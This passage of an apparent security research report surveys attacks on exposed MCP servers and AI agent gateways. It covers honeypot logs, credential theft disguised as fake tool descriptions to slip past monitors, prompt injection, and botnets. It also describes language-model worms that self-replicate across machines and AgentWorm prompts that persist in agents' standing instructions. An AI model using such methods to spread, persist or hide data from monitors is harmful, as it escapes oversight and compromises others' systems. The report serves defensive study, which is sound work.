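It can also be hard to tell which tools only read data. The March 2025 revision of MCP let servers label tools as read-only or destructive, but older servers lack these labels, and a server's own label could be wrong. If an agent handles the tool's requests, a request for information might lead the agent to run commands.

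The researchers limited their tests. Padilla ran no tests designed to overload a server and opened at most three connections at a time to each cloud-hosted domain. Zhou and colleagues tested logins with their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. They also say they didn't call sensitive tools at scale, though they presumably ran at least one query on the customer-management server to learn what it held.

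Live testing can also help the people it puts at risk. The company with the customer-management server apparently didn't know that outsiders could query it until Zhou and colleagues got in touch. Padilla found that some developers fixed a reported flaw within a day, but others didn't reply for weeks or had abandoned the project and left the server running.

Testing copies of servers avoids most of these objections. Zha and colleagues contacted no live servers but still found flaws serious enough to report to maintainers. Researchers could also test a copy of a popular server program, then use Censys's existing comparison of tool names to count the live servers that list exactly the same tools. This would give a rough count of servers running the flawed code without anyone calling their tools, but it would not show which hold real data.

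## What honeypots show about who contacts exposed agent services

A honeypot can show whether other people are finding open tool servers, whereas a scan can only find the servers and a test call can only show what is behind them. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so everyone who contacts it is uninvited, and its logs record how soon they came and what they tried.

Censys, Shodan and academic researchers also contact honeypots, because they scan every address they can. Their opening handshake can look the same as an attacker's, and intent usually becomes clear only in later requests, for example when a visitor lists the tools and then tries to run a command. A honeypot therefore reveals little about what its visitors want unless its tools seem callable.

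### The first MCP decoys

GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, tested three kinds of MCP decoy in late 2025. One needed no credential, one required an API key, and the third imitated a developer's server with an exposed key to see whether anyone would use it. Visitors found every decoy within days, but activity then levelled off. The logs contained only the one-off web and SSH probes that reach any public machine, and no attacks specific to MCP.

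GreyNoise concluded that people were noticing MCP servers but not yet pursuing them, although its wider sensor network was already recording more and more probes for such servers. The experiment also didn't include a server with its code published on GitHub, as mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* points out, so the decoys would have missed attackers who choose their targets by reading code.

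Other AI software was attracting much more attention than MCP servers. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* describes a decoy based on the model server Ollama that recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. One campaign tried to make the server connect to outside addresses, and another catalogued exposed models. Model servers may attract more attacks because they give attackers free computing straight away, while an MCP server is only as useful as its tools.

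Attacks on MCP servers followed within about two months. OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026), a repost of GreyNoise's findings, describes a campaign in the week of 3 to 9 January that exploited command injection in MCP servers.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a decoy that Pillar Security ran for 40 days from December. The decoy recorded 35,000 attack sessions, and by late January 60% of the traffic was reconnaissance for MCP servers. Cohen and Fogel attribute this reconnaissance to one group, so the 60% reflects that group's activity rather than the number of attackers interested in MCP.

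A separate criminal operation in the same data resold access to other people's language models. It typically tested a newly exposed service two to eight hours after public scanning, so Cohen and Fogel infer that it was either watching Shodan and Censys or running its own scans. The scan engines used for many exposure counts may therefore also help attackers find targets.

### Probes for agent files and MCP servers

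Attackers can also look for agent software's files on ordinary websites. In the week of 2 to 9 March, GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) reported systematic searches for the credentials of AI coding assistants. The SANS Internet Storm Center collects logs from volunteers' sensors. Its *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reported 52 requests between 10 March and 13 April for files belonging to OpenClaw, Claude, Hugging Face and OpenAI, all from one address.

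These requests would succeed only if someone had accidentally put private files on a public website. They would not normally find an OpenClaw gateway, so they don't show whether anyone was probing the tens of thousands of control panels that scans had counted by then.

The centre's July diary has better evidence about MCP. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web server that hosted a WordPress site and a few other sites. It was a real server and ran no AI software, but it received about 200 AI-related requests, including valid MCP handshakes from 49 addresses.

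Santander Pelaez takes the 49 addresses as evidence of a broad scan by more than one researcher. That may be right, but a single scanner can use many addresses, and some of the handshakes may have come from surveys like those described earlier. The example handshake in the diary proposes protocol version 2025-03-26, which Censys's probe probably proposes too. The server had no MCP service to answer, so we can't tell from the logs what the visitors would have done next.

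Other requests in the same logs are harder to explain as research. Some looked for coding assistants' stored credentials, and others tried to make the server fetch and return a cloud access token.

In a SANS diary from about November 2026, Ullrich described a newer variation in which one address sent requests meant for GPUStack, software that runs AI models across several machines. Each request had a header that made it appear to come from the machine itself, which flawed versions of GPUStack accept in place of a login. A similar mistake could leave early OpenClaw panels open when they were behind misconfigured reverse proxies.

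### InferD's 24,192 requests

The most fully documented decoy is InferD, an academic project in which a single server imitated 14 AI services, including LiteLLM, an MCP server and an OpenClaw gateway (Hammouchi and Lenzini, *InferD*, 2026). The server answers with prewritten replies and never runs anything a visitor sends.

Over eight weeks between May and July 2026, InferD received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. The first arrived within hours, although the researchers had not advertised the server. Of the addresses, 71% sent only one request, and many belonged to known scanning services. Almost two-thirds of the requests were only for the front page or a list of models. Most visitors were therefore cataloguing exposed servers, whether for research or for a later attack.

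In the clearest attack, three addresses (0.13% of the visitors) sent 601 requests. The requests contained a program for stealing cloud credentials and targeted a LiteLLM feature that tests connections to MCP servers. To run a test, LiteLLM starts whatever program the caller names, so an attacker can name a malicious one. This program would have searched the machine for passwords and keys, then returned them inside the description of a fake MCP tool, so a monitor that looks only for unusual outgoing connections would miss the theft.

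A second version arrived three days after the first and could also collect credentials from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so someone was still developing the program. All three addresses sent the same unusual text to identify their software. One operator may have controlled all three, or separate operators may have used the same tool.

The paper gives no separate result for the OpenClaw decoy, and other sources provide little evidence. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026), the log of another decoy control panel, lists six low-severity attempts from four addresses. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* states that researchers confirmed active exploitation, but it is an AI-generated summary that doesn't identify a case anyone could check.

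### Why InferD's lack of agent sessions is weak evidence

InferD recorded no sessions in which a visitor made a series of tool calls, as an AI agent would. This might seem to show that AI agents rarely attack exposed services. Nobody used InferD's planted credentials either, which is unsurprising because the researchers had not yet put them anywhere thieves collect credentials.

Hammouchi and Lenzini caution against that reading. They ran one server for a short time, and a capable visitor could tell that it was fake. InferD can't reason, so a visitor could ask it a question with a checkable answer and leave when the reply made no sense. It also answers in milliseconds, while a real model often needs seconds. And if a visitor sends a command that should make it contact the visitor's own server, it never does. The visitors most able to carry out a long attack are therefore the most likely to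 leave early.

An automated agent might also give up without recognising the decoy, since canned replies would soon leave it with nothing useful to do.

Another decoy had a very different result in the same months. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment with an MCP server that required no authentication. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used MCP, and 24 exploited the server's tools. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, and someone later used three stolen credentials against a live Amazon cloud account.

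The activity on this server suggests that InferD's result did not reflect a general lack of interest in calling tools. The comparison is limited because it is unclear from the summary how the decoy produced its replies or whether the callers were agents, scripts or people. A few persistent visitors could also account for most of the increase.

Zenity, a security company that ran decoys in several regions, found more direct evidence of agents. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, and some visitors used the decoys to power their own agents. One connected an autonomous hacking agent called Strix, directed it at a French online shop and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Another ran a workflow with five sub-agents after using up its paid credit with a model provider.

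InferD is poorly suited to recording this kind of abuse, because an agent can't get far without a model that gives useful answers. But a decoy with a working model could help attack someone else. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes this trade-off between an overly permissive decoy that can harm others and an obviously fake one that researchers learn almost nothing from.

### Live attacks on LiteLLM and agent software

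In September 2026, Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* described attacks on decoys imitating LiteLLM, Flowise, Langflow, Ollama and other AI software. Attackers used the same LiteLLM connection test as in the InferD case, this time to install a cryptocurrency miner. The malicious program then completed an MCP handshake, so the test appeared to succeed. It returned its output in a fake tool description, as the credential stealer was designed to do.

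Two independent teams thus saw attackers break in the same way and use the same unusual method to return data. This is probably the best-supported finding about live attacks involving MCP. The flaw is in LiteLLM's feature for testing MCP servers, so a count of exposed MCP servers would not show how many machines have it. A count of LiteLLM installations by version would be more useful.

Attackers also tried to steal the model keys that LiteLLM holds. Zenity recorded almost 3,000 attempts through another flaw, from more than 20 addresses. A third flaw was disclosed on 10 April, and attackers tried it on Zenity's decoys within five days. Microsoft (2026) investigated activity against three AI systems at real companies: a LiteLLM gateway, a document-search platform called RAGFlow and a workflow program called Kestra.

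Wiz also reports attacks on a flaw that made LiteLLM's MCP gateway accept any token, even a single character. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* dates an attack on the decoys to 7 July, about three months after the fix. The published example is weak evidence, though, because it shows a request for a list of models with the token "x", while Expert Insights reports that the flaw gives access only to MCP servers. The scanner Ullrich described also used "x" as a key when looking for models elsewhere, so the example may just be a routine guess.

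The prompt-injection attacks would be a more important finding, because they would show real attackers trying to give orders to exposed agents. On decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, someone tried to make the software run a command that contacted an outside server. If the software contacted that server, the attacker would know the command had worked, even if the agent's reply didn't mention it. Some successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner.

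However, Wiz inferred the prompts from the processes that ran on the decoys rather than capturing them, and the prompt in its report is a reconstruction. At least some of the commands could have arrived another way, since Node-RED, a tool for building automated workflows, can run commands without a language model. The evidence that the commands ran is therefore stronger than the evidence that prompt injection caused them.

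### What changed between November 2025 and September 2026

In late 2025, GreyNoise's decoys attracted no attacks specific to MCP. By the following summer, several teams had recorded people trying to run malicious programs through MCP servers or the software that connects to them. The change is probably real, because GreyNoise recorded such attacks in January 2026 and later decoys with very different designs did too.

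The size of the change is unknown. The table converts the published totals into daily averages.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise Security Tech | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,000 attack sessions on an Ollama decoy | At least 740 |
| Cohen and Fogel | 40 days, December to January | 35,000 attack sessions on a decoy | 875 |
| Bruneau | 10 March to 13 April | 52 requests for AI-related files | 1.5 |
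| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July | 24,192 requests to 14 imitated AI services | 432 |
| Santander Pelaez | 14 days, published in July | About 200 AI-related requests to an ordinary web server | 14 |

The highest average is almost 600 times the lowest, and the averages don't rise over time. They mostly reflect what each machine seemed to offer and what the researchers counted. One session can contain many requests, and one busy visitor can account for most of a total. Figures can also be inconsistent within a study. Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 attacks a day, which would match their total over 36 days, not 40.

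None of these studies can estimate the chance that an ordinary exposed MCP server will be attacked in a given month. To estimate that, researchers would need to run many identical decoys on different kinds of networks and report the quiet ones as well as the busy ones. GreyNoise's first report is unusually valuable because it describes quiet decoys.

### Has an exposed agent service infected others?

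The closest known case is NadMesh, a botnet, meaning a group of infected machines under one operator's control. QiAnXin XLab, a Chinese security lab, first saw it in early July, according to the lab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026). Infected machines scan for new victims and pass the malware on. The first attack listed is to call a command-running tool on an open MCP server. This doesn't need a software flaw, because the server already runs commands for anyone who connects.

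In *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026), Datadog reports running the same malware in an isolated laboratory. Within two minutes, and without receiving orders, the malware tried to connect to 742 addresses. When researchers gave it an imitation MCP server, it completed the handshake, listed the tools and sent a harmless test command through the one for running commands. It then reported the reply to an imitation of its operator's server.

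An open MCP server with such a tool could therefore become infected and start looking for others, but XLab doesn't say how many machines NadMesh infected through MCP. Callahan (2026) reports in *NadMesh Botnet Marks the Shift From AI Compute Theft to Credential Harvesting* that MCP commands made up only 0.78% of the attack traffic XLab observed, compared with 30% for attacks on Docker and 22% for attacks on Jenkins, a program for building and testing software.

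The operator's own figures are inconclusive. According to Callahan, one part of the botnet's control panel showed 12 active machines and another showed 16. The panel listed 3,811 stolen Amazon keys, but The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) notes that this total is only the operator's claim.

Honeypots may also undercount NadMesh attacks. QiAnXin XLab published a script from the botnet's operator that blacklists an address after ten or more infection attempts not recorded as failures. The operator apparently assumes any machine that keeps accepting the malware without joining the botnet is a honeypot. An unconvincing honeypot would soon stop receiving attacks that real servers still receive.

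Two other botnets involve agent software less directly. Akamai found one, Zerobot, exploiting a flaw in the workflow program n8n in mid-January 2026 to spread a version of Mirai, malware that usually infects routers and cameras. The attack targets n8n itself rather than any agent it runs. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet that breaks in through exposed Docker services and then installs an AI agent, which its operators control through Telegram. Because the attackers bring the agent with them, a count of exposed agents would not have identified the machines at risk.

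Real attackers have also sent hostile instructions to agents without contacting an exposed service. Pillar Security found 23 proposed changes to public GitHub projects, all from one account. Seventeen would have added a malicious MCP server to a project's settings. When researchers queried that server, it returned three harmless results and then instructions to look for credentials and use other tools. This attack doesn't require the victim to have an open port, so a honeypot that only logs incoming connections would record nothing.

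One account submitted all of these proposals, and there is no sign that agents that read the instructions passed them on, so the proposals aren't evidence of a self-propagating prompt. There appears to be no published case of an exposed agent service spreading such a prompt to other agents outside an experiment. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that most of the evidence for attacks spreading between agents comes from controlled conditions.

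## Worms that search for hosts: where an exposure count does matter

NadMesh finds victims by probing addresses. An exposure count matters for this kind of malware because the more vulnerable hosts there are, the sooner a probe reaches one.

### The random-scanning model

Suppose a worm can infect V hosts on the public internet, and each infected host probes s randomly chosen IPv4 addresses a second. There are 2^32 addresses, so each probe has a V/2^32 chance of reaching a vulnerable host. At the start of an outbreak, one infected host therefore finds sV/2^32 new victims a second. Once the worm has infected a share i of the vulnerable hosts, only 1 − i of these hits lead to a new infection. The infected share grows as

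di/dt = (sV / 2^32) × i × (1 − i)

The number of infected hosts grows exponentially at first, doubling every 2^32 × ln 2 / (sV) seconds, and growth slows as the worm runs out of new hosts.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this model to a real worm. They wrote that even a host with a poor connection could probe more than 100 addresses a second, so this estimate uses s = 100. If V is 21,639, the number of OpenClaw panels that Censys counted on 31 January 2026, infections would double about every 23 minutes. If V is 135,000, SecurityScorecard's total from February, they would double every 3.7 minutes.

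A worm also infects half of a larger population sooner. If V doubles, the number of infected hosts has to double one more time to reach half, but each doubling takes half as long. Starting from one host, the worm would need about 5.5 hours to infect half of the 21,639 panels, but only about an hour to infect half of the 135,000.

This calculation is only an illustration. It treats every panel as vulnerable, although most asked for a token. It also assumes that nobody patches or disconnects a host, and that one probe is enough to test an address. Fewer than half of the panels in Hunt.io's data were on OpenClaw's default port. At that share, a worm that tried only the default port would have about 10,200 possible victims, and infections would double every 48 minutes. MCP servers have no standard port, so a search for them would be slower still.

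Clustering can make a worm spread faster. Code Red II, a worm from August 2001, sent seven in eight of its probes to addresses similar to the infected machine's, a strategy Staniford and colleagues judged quite successful. Censys found that at least 30% of OpenClaw panels were on Alibaba Cloud, so a worm that favoured nearby addresses might spread faster than the model predicts.

### Which exposed hosts could spread a worm

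A host can spread a worm that relies on open gateways only if it requires no credential, lets a stranger run code and can probe other addresses. The table applies these conditions one at a time to the Censys count, with s still at 100.

| Panels included | Number | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All panels | 21,639 | 23 minutes |
| Those that need no credential (4%) | 866 | 9.5 hours |
| Those that also let a stranger run code (half of these) | 433 | 19 hours |
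| Those that can also probe outward (half again) | 216 | 38 hours |

The 4% is a generous estimate based on reports that hundreds of panels were open in late January. The two 50% figures are guesses, chosen only to show the effect. Only one panel in 100 meets all the conditions, which makes the outbreak 100 times slower. The last condition slows the worm but doesn't protect the host, because a machine that can't probe outward can still be infected.

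The data on MCP servers requires less guesswork. Censys counted 12,520 services in April, and a worm that could infect all of them would have a doubling time of 40 minutes. The doubling time would be 12 hours if the worm could infect only the 687 with tools that seemed to offer control of the system, and 3.8 days if it could infect only the roughly 90 with an explicitly named command tool.

Published counts of "exploitable" panels are a poor substitute for V. Admin By Request, a security company, repeats a SecurityScorecard finding that attackers could run code on more than 50,000 of the 135,000 instances, or 37%. Li and colleagues repeat a figure of 15,000 out of about 500,000, or 3%. Such counts can include panels with flaws that a scanning worm can't use, such as the one that requires the owner to open a malicious link.

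A slow worm may not spread at all. Its reproduction number is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes at the start of an outbreak. If this number is below 1, the outbreak dies out. We can estimate the reproduction number by multiplying the number of victims an infected host finds per day by the number of days it stays infected and online.

With 90 vulnerable servers and 100 probes a second, each infected host finds 0.18 victims a day. Padilla measured 41.6% churn over three days, which implies that a server stays online for about 5.6 days on average and gives a reproduction number of almost exactly 1. But failed probes probably inflated that churn. Karl and colleagues found that 46% of their open hosts had disappeared or closed after four weeks, which implies an average of 45 days online and a reproduction number of about 8.

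The probing rate matters just as much. In Datadog's laboratory, NadMesh probed about six addresses a second. At that rate, a worm would have a reproduction number of at most 0.5 among these 90 servers, so it would need other targets to keep spreading. NadMesh has other targets, since most of its attacks are on other software.

### Code Red, Slammer and Mirai

Three earlier worms show how well the model works. Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software on 19 July 2001, and Moore, Shannon and Brown detected more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours (*Code-Red*). Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003 and infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). Mirai appeared in August 2016 and infected cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had default passwords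 (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*).

| Worm | Hosts infected | Probes per host per second | Measured doubling time | Doubling time in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Red | 359,000 | About 11 | 37 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Slammer | At least 75,000 | About 4,000 | 8.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Mirai | 64,500 in 20 hours, 600,000 at its peak | Probably fewer than 10 for most | 75 minutes | – |

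The model is close for Slammer. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Working backwards from that gives about 88,000 vulnerable hosts, which fits the researchers' view that 75,000 was a minimum.

For Code Red, the model is almost three times too fast. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, because Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected server initially found 1.8 others an hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes instead of 37. Many vulnerable machines were probably also switched off for part of the day. Computers usually repeat a connection request that gets no answer, so 11 probes may have reached fewer than 11 addresses.

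Code Red also provides a natural experiment, because the same code spread again on 1 August, after some owners had patched their servers. This time each infected server found only about 0.7 others an hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that just under 40% of the original vulnerable hosts remained. But Moore, Shannon and Brown tested random samples of the July victims and found that only about 32% had the patch before the second outbreak, which would leave about 68% vulnerable. Having fewer vulnerable hosts slowed the worm, but patching probably doesn't explain the whole change. Some internet providers also blocked web traffic to and from their customers.

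Slammer spread much faster than Code Red because its whole attack fitted into one small packet and it didn't have to wait for a reply. Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to target software with 20,000 or fewer exposed hosts, since a random probe would rarely find one. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour. About 20,000 OpenClaw panels were already exposed in January 2026, but an attack on a panel would need a two-way connection, which makes Slammer's speed harder to reach.

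Mirai scanned slowly. Most infected devices sent less than 250 bytes of probes a second, which is at most about six 40-byte probes. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that weak hardware, inefficient password guessing or a bottleneck in the attackers' own servers could have slowed it.

### How well earlier counts predicted the victims

An exposure count made before Code Red would have greatly overestimated how many servers the worm infected. Staniford and colleagues cite a survey of 12.6 million web servers, about 26% of which would have been vulnerable to a new flaw in Microsoft's software. That is about 3.3 million servers, nine times as many as Code Red infected.

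Such a survey would also have missed many of the victims. The number of active infections rose sharply around 8am local time and fell in the evening, which is unusual for web servers. Moore, Shannon and Brown suspect that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

Even after an outbreak, it can be difficult to count the infected machines. In August 2001, Code Red infections appeared at 2 million addresses over about two weeks, but at most 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Internet providers often give a computer a new address, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Researchers could establish only a minimum for Slammer, because a mistake in the worm's random-number generator kept some infected hosts from ever probing the monitored addresses.

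The size of the Mirai outbreak was easier to predict than its location. An earlier botnet, Carna, had compromised 420,000 devices with default passwords, and Mirai settled at 200,000 to 300,000 within weeks. But a count of devices that accepted Telnet, the old remote-login protocol Mirai first used, would have been a poor guide to which countries had the most infections. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 11% of those devices and 41.5% of the infections, while China had 22.5% of the devices and 6.5% of the infections. The difference probably reflects which brands people bought in each country, because the weak passwords came from particular manufacturers.

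### Target lists

With 21,639 panels on the internet, a worm that scans at random would try about 198,000 addresses for each panel it found. An attacker who takes the panels' addresses from a scan engine can skip this search.

Staniford and colleagues called a worm's starting list of potentially vulnerable addresses a hit-list, and named public surveys as one way to obtain it. A worm that scans at random spends most of its time infecting the first 10,000 hosts, and a hit-list shortens that stage. In their simulation of 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm with a hit-list of 10,000 addresses and a coordinated search infected nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. They estimated that a worm with a complete list could infect 3 million servers in under 30 seconds.

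When a worm has a complete list of exposed hosts, its speed depends on how long each infection takes and what share of the listed hosts is vulnerable, rather than on V/2^32. If 4% of panels need no credential, a worm working from the list finds an open one about once in 25 tries, compared with about once in 5 million for random probing. The number of vulnerable hosts, V, still limits how many the worm can infect, but a small V gives their owners little extra time to respond.

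An attacker with such a list may not need a worm. At 100 addresses a second, one machine could contact all 21,639 panels in under four minutes. Breaking into them would take longer, but a single attacker could still work through the list without using infected hosts. For a population this small, an exposure count is therefore at least as relevant to direct attacks as to worms.

Errors that make an exposure count unreliable do much less harm to a worm's target list. Staniford and colleagues argue that a list is still effective if only 10% to 20% of its hosts are vulnerable. If the records were as stale as ZoomEye's, the count would be ten times too high, but an attacker could still use the list and would waste nine probes in ten.

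An exposure count isn't a strict upper limit on infections either, because an infected host may be able to reach private machines that internet scans can't. Moore, Shannon and Brown found 390 Code Red infections at addresses reserved for private networks, and thought there were probably many more they couldn't observe. A worm that infected an exposed gateway might reach the owner's other machines in the same way.

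### A worm that works out its own attacks

Code Red and Slammer could each exploit only one flaw, so V was the number of hosts with that flaw. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to choose an attack for each host. They used an openly available model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

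The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and simulated smart devices. They had given each machine at least one weakness, such as an unpatched flaw, a default password or a faulty setting. They ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting from one infected machine and leaving the worm alone for seven days.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs. The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified.

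The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%, usually because it wrote faulty attack code. Once it had control, it copied itself 88% of the time, using tools the researchers had written for that purpose. Multiplying the last two rates shows that about 39% of attempts produced a new copy, so each copy would have to make at least 2.6 attempts on average for the worm to keep spreading. The copies managed this by retrying difficult hosts.

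The worm didn't have to search for rare targets, because every machine on its network was vulnerable and none had active defences. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how fast such a worm would spread across the internet, where vulnerable hosts are scarce. Infections also grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially, so the random-scanning model would describe them poorly.

The worm probably also spread faster in the experiment than it would in practice. In the main runs, a shared pool of processors ran the language model for every copy, so the worm didn't have to set up its own. In separate tests, that step worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Machines without a suitable processor had to send their requests to a machine that had one. Many exposed agent gateways probably lack one too, because cheap rented servers rarely include them.

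In a second experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a model broke into a server, copied itself there and started the copy, which then attacked the next server. Three such steps, across machines in four countries, took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each server had a different weakness, but the researchers had set the order of the machines in advance.

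That is about 54 minutes per step. In the random-scanning model, a host making 100 probes a second would need 33 minutes to find one of 21,639 vulnerable hosts, so copying would take longer than searching. With 866 vulnerable hosts, the search would take almost 14 hours, and copying would add little to the total. The speed at which a worm carrying a large model spreads therefore depends less on V when there are many vulnerable hosts.

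The success rates in both experiments will probably rise as models improve, and newer models are already available. Air and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed a single break-in and copy in 6% of runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. Both copied the files of an openly available model because they had no access to their own.

### Why a count of one product can be too low

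For a worm that can use many weaknesses, V is the number of hosts with at least one of them. A count of OpenClaw panels or MCP servers covers only a small part of that population. Censys counted about 54,000 OpenClaw panels in July, but nearly 268,000 systems running any of 44 AI products. If a worm could infect 10% of either group, its doubling time at 100 probes a second would be 92 minutes for the panels alone and 19 minutes for all the AI systems. The worm could also target hosts that don't run AI software, so the true V could be much larger.

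In late November 2016, some Mirai operators began to exploit a flaw in home routers as well as default passwords. The number of infected devices then rose briefly to 600,000, at least twice the earlier level. A count of devices with default passwords would have missed many of the new victims, which were concentrated in Europe rather than South America and Southeast Asia.

The number of vulnerable hosts can also rise suddenly while the exposure count stays the same. Guan and colleagues tested their worm on three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read public information about the flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A fully patched product could therefore become a target within days of a new disclosure, before many owners install the fix.

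The machines that the worm infected in that experiment were also on a simulated company network. On real company networks, most machines have no public address. An exposed agent gateway could let such a worm into the company's network, but the number of machines it infected afterwards would depend on the private network.

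## Prompts that spread by message and shared content: where an exposure count misleads

A self-propagating prompt only has to be somewhere that agents will read it, such as a chat group, a shared document or an add-on. It doesn't need its next victim's address, which a scanning worm has to find.

### How hostile text reaches an agent with no open port

Suppose an OpenClaw agent runs on a laptop behind a home router. The router hides the gateway from internet scans but lets through replies to connections the laptop started. The agent gets its messages in these replies. For example, the gateway contacts Telegram's servers, which send back any new messages, including those from strangers if the agent is in a group chat.

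Web pages arrive the same way, because the agent requests them. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) also lists documents, emails and tool call results as routes for hostile instructions.

Prompts can also spread through shared skills. An OpenClaw skill is mostly a page of written instructions, which owners download from a public registry called ClawHub. *After the Party* found that the most popular 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, so a hostile change to one popular skill could reach many agents. Few people visibly check the skills, since 78% had neither a star nor a comment.

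To spread the text further, an agent must also write somewhere that other agents read, such as the same group chat. Posting there uses an outgoing connection too, so the whole cycle can work without an open port.

### Visible to a scan, or able to spread a prompt

Whether a scan can find a program and whether that program can spread a prompt are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

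| | Reads others' text and passes it on | Doesn't pass on others' text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by scans | An OpenClaw gateway with a public control panel, whose agent takes part in a group chat | A public MCP server that returns the temperature for a given city |
| Not found by scans | An OpenClaw agent on a laptop behind a home router, in the same group chat | A local MCP server that converts units for one person's code editor |

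An exposure count covers only agents whose gateways can be reached from the internet, but self-propagating prompts can spread through any agent that reads messages or shared content, whether or not its gateway is exposed. The count would still be a useful guide to this risk if scans found a known and steady share of these agents, but nobody has measured that share. For OpenClaw it is probably small, because private gateways seem to outnumber public ones.

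The exposure count and the risk of a prompt spreading can also change independently. If every owner of a public gateway moved it behind a router, the exposure count would fall to zero, but the agents would still be in the same group chats, and a prompt could spread among them as easily as before.

### AgentWorm

*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of spread on OpenClaw. A later version of the paper calls the worm AgentWorm. An infected agent in a chat channel tries to get a second agent to add the worm's text to its standing instructions, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. If the second agent does so, it follows the new instructions after each restart and tries to infect other agents.

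The researchers ran 2,250 trials, divided equally among five language models. A trial succeeded only if the second agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. This happened in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. The worm could arrive through a web page, a shared skill or a direct message. Shared skills worked best, succeeding 82% of the time.

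The saved instructions also persisted through five restarts in all 90 further trials, because no agent removed them on its own.

The researchers then followed chains of infection for up to five hops. The average chain reached 4.8 hops with shared skills but only 3.0 with direct messages, because each model reworded the message and gradually weakened it. A skill or web page doesn't change this way because agents pass on a link to it.

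OpenClaw's sandbox, an isolated container for the agent's tools, stopped the worm in every trial. An agent in the sandbox could change only a temporary copy of its standing instructions, and the change disappeared when the session ended. Blocking agents from running commands made the worm's harmful commands fail, but agents still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction.

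These success rates would probably be lower outside the laboratory. All the agents ran on one machine and communicated through a simulated chat channel. Real channels contain other conversation that might distract an agent, and people who might notice an odd request to change its settings. Zhang and colleagues also expect lower success rates, as well as slower spread.

Written warnings worked much better in one study than in another. When Zhang and colleagues told agents not to change their own instructions at a stranger's request, the success rate of the worm, AgentWorm, fell from 65% to 37%. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents adopt and pass on, and found that a brief warning made agents almost immune. One possible reason for the gap is that AgentWorm is disguised as a routine setup step, so an agent may not recognise it as what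 the warning describes. The two studies also used mostly different models, which could explain some of the difference.

### The projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used their results to project how AgentWorm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. The model has three main inputs:

- k is the number of other agents that each agent contacts in one cycle of interaction.
- ASR, the attack success rate, is the chance that a contact leads to infection.
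- r, the recovery rate, is the share of infected agents that their owners clean up in each cycle. A cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

At the start, each infected agent causes k × ASR new infections per cycle. With five contacts and a success rate of 0.40, that is two, so the number of infected agents triples in each cycle if nobody cleans any up. Growth slows as fewer uninfected agents remain, and eventually new infections and recoveries balance. The infected share then settles at

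1 − g/b, where b = ln(1 + k × ASR) and g = −ln(1 − r)

The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates, so b is the infection rate and g is the recovery rate. If g is larger than b, the formula gives a negative number, meaning the outbreak dies out.

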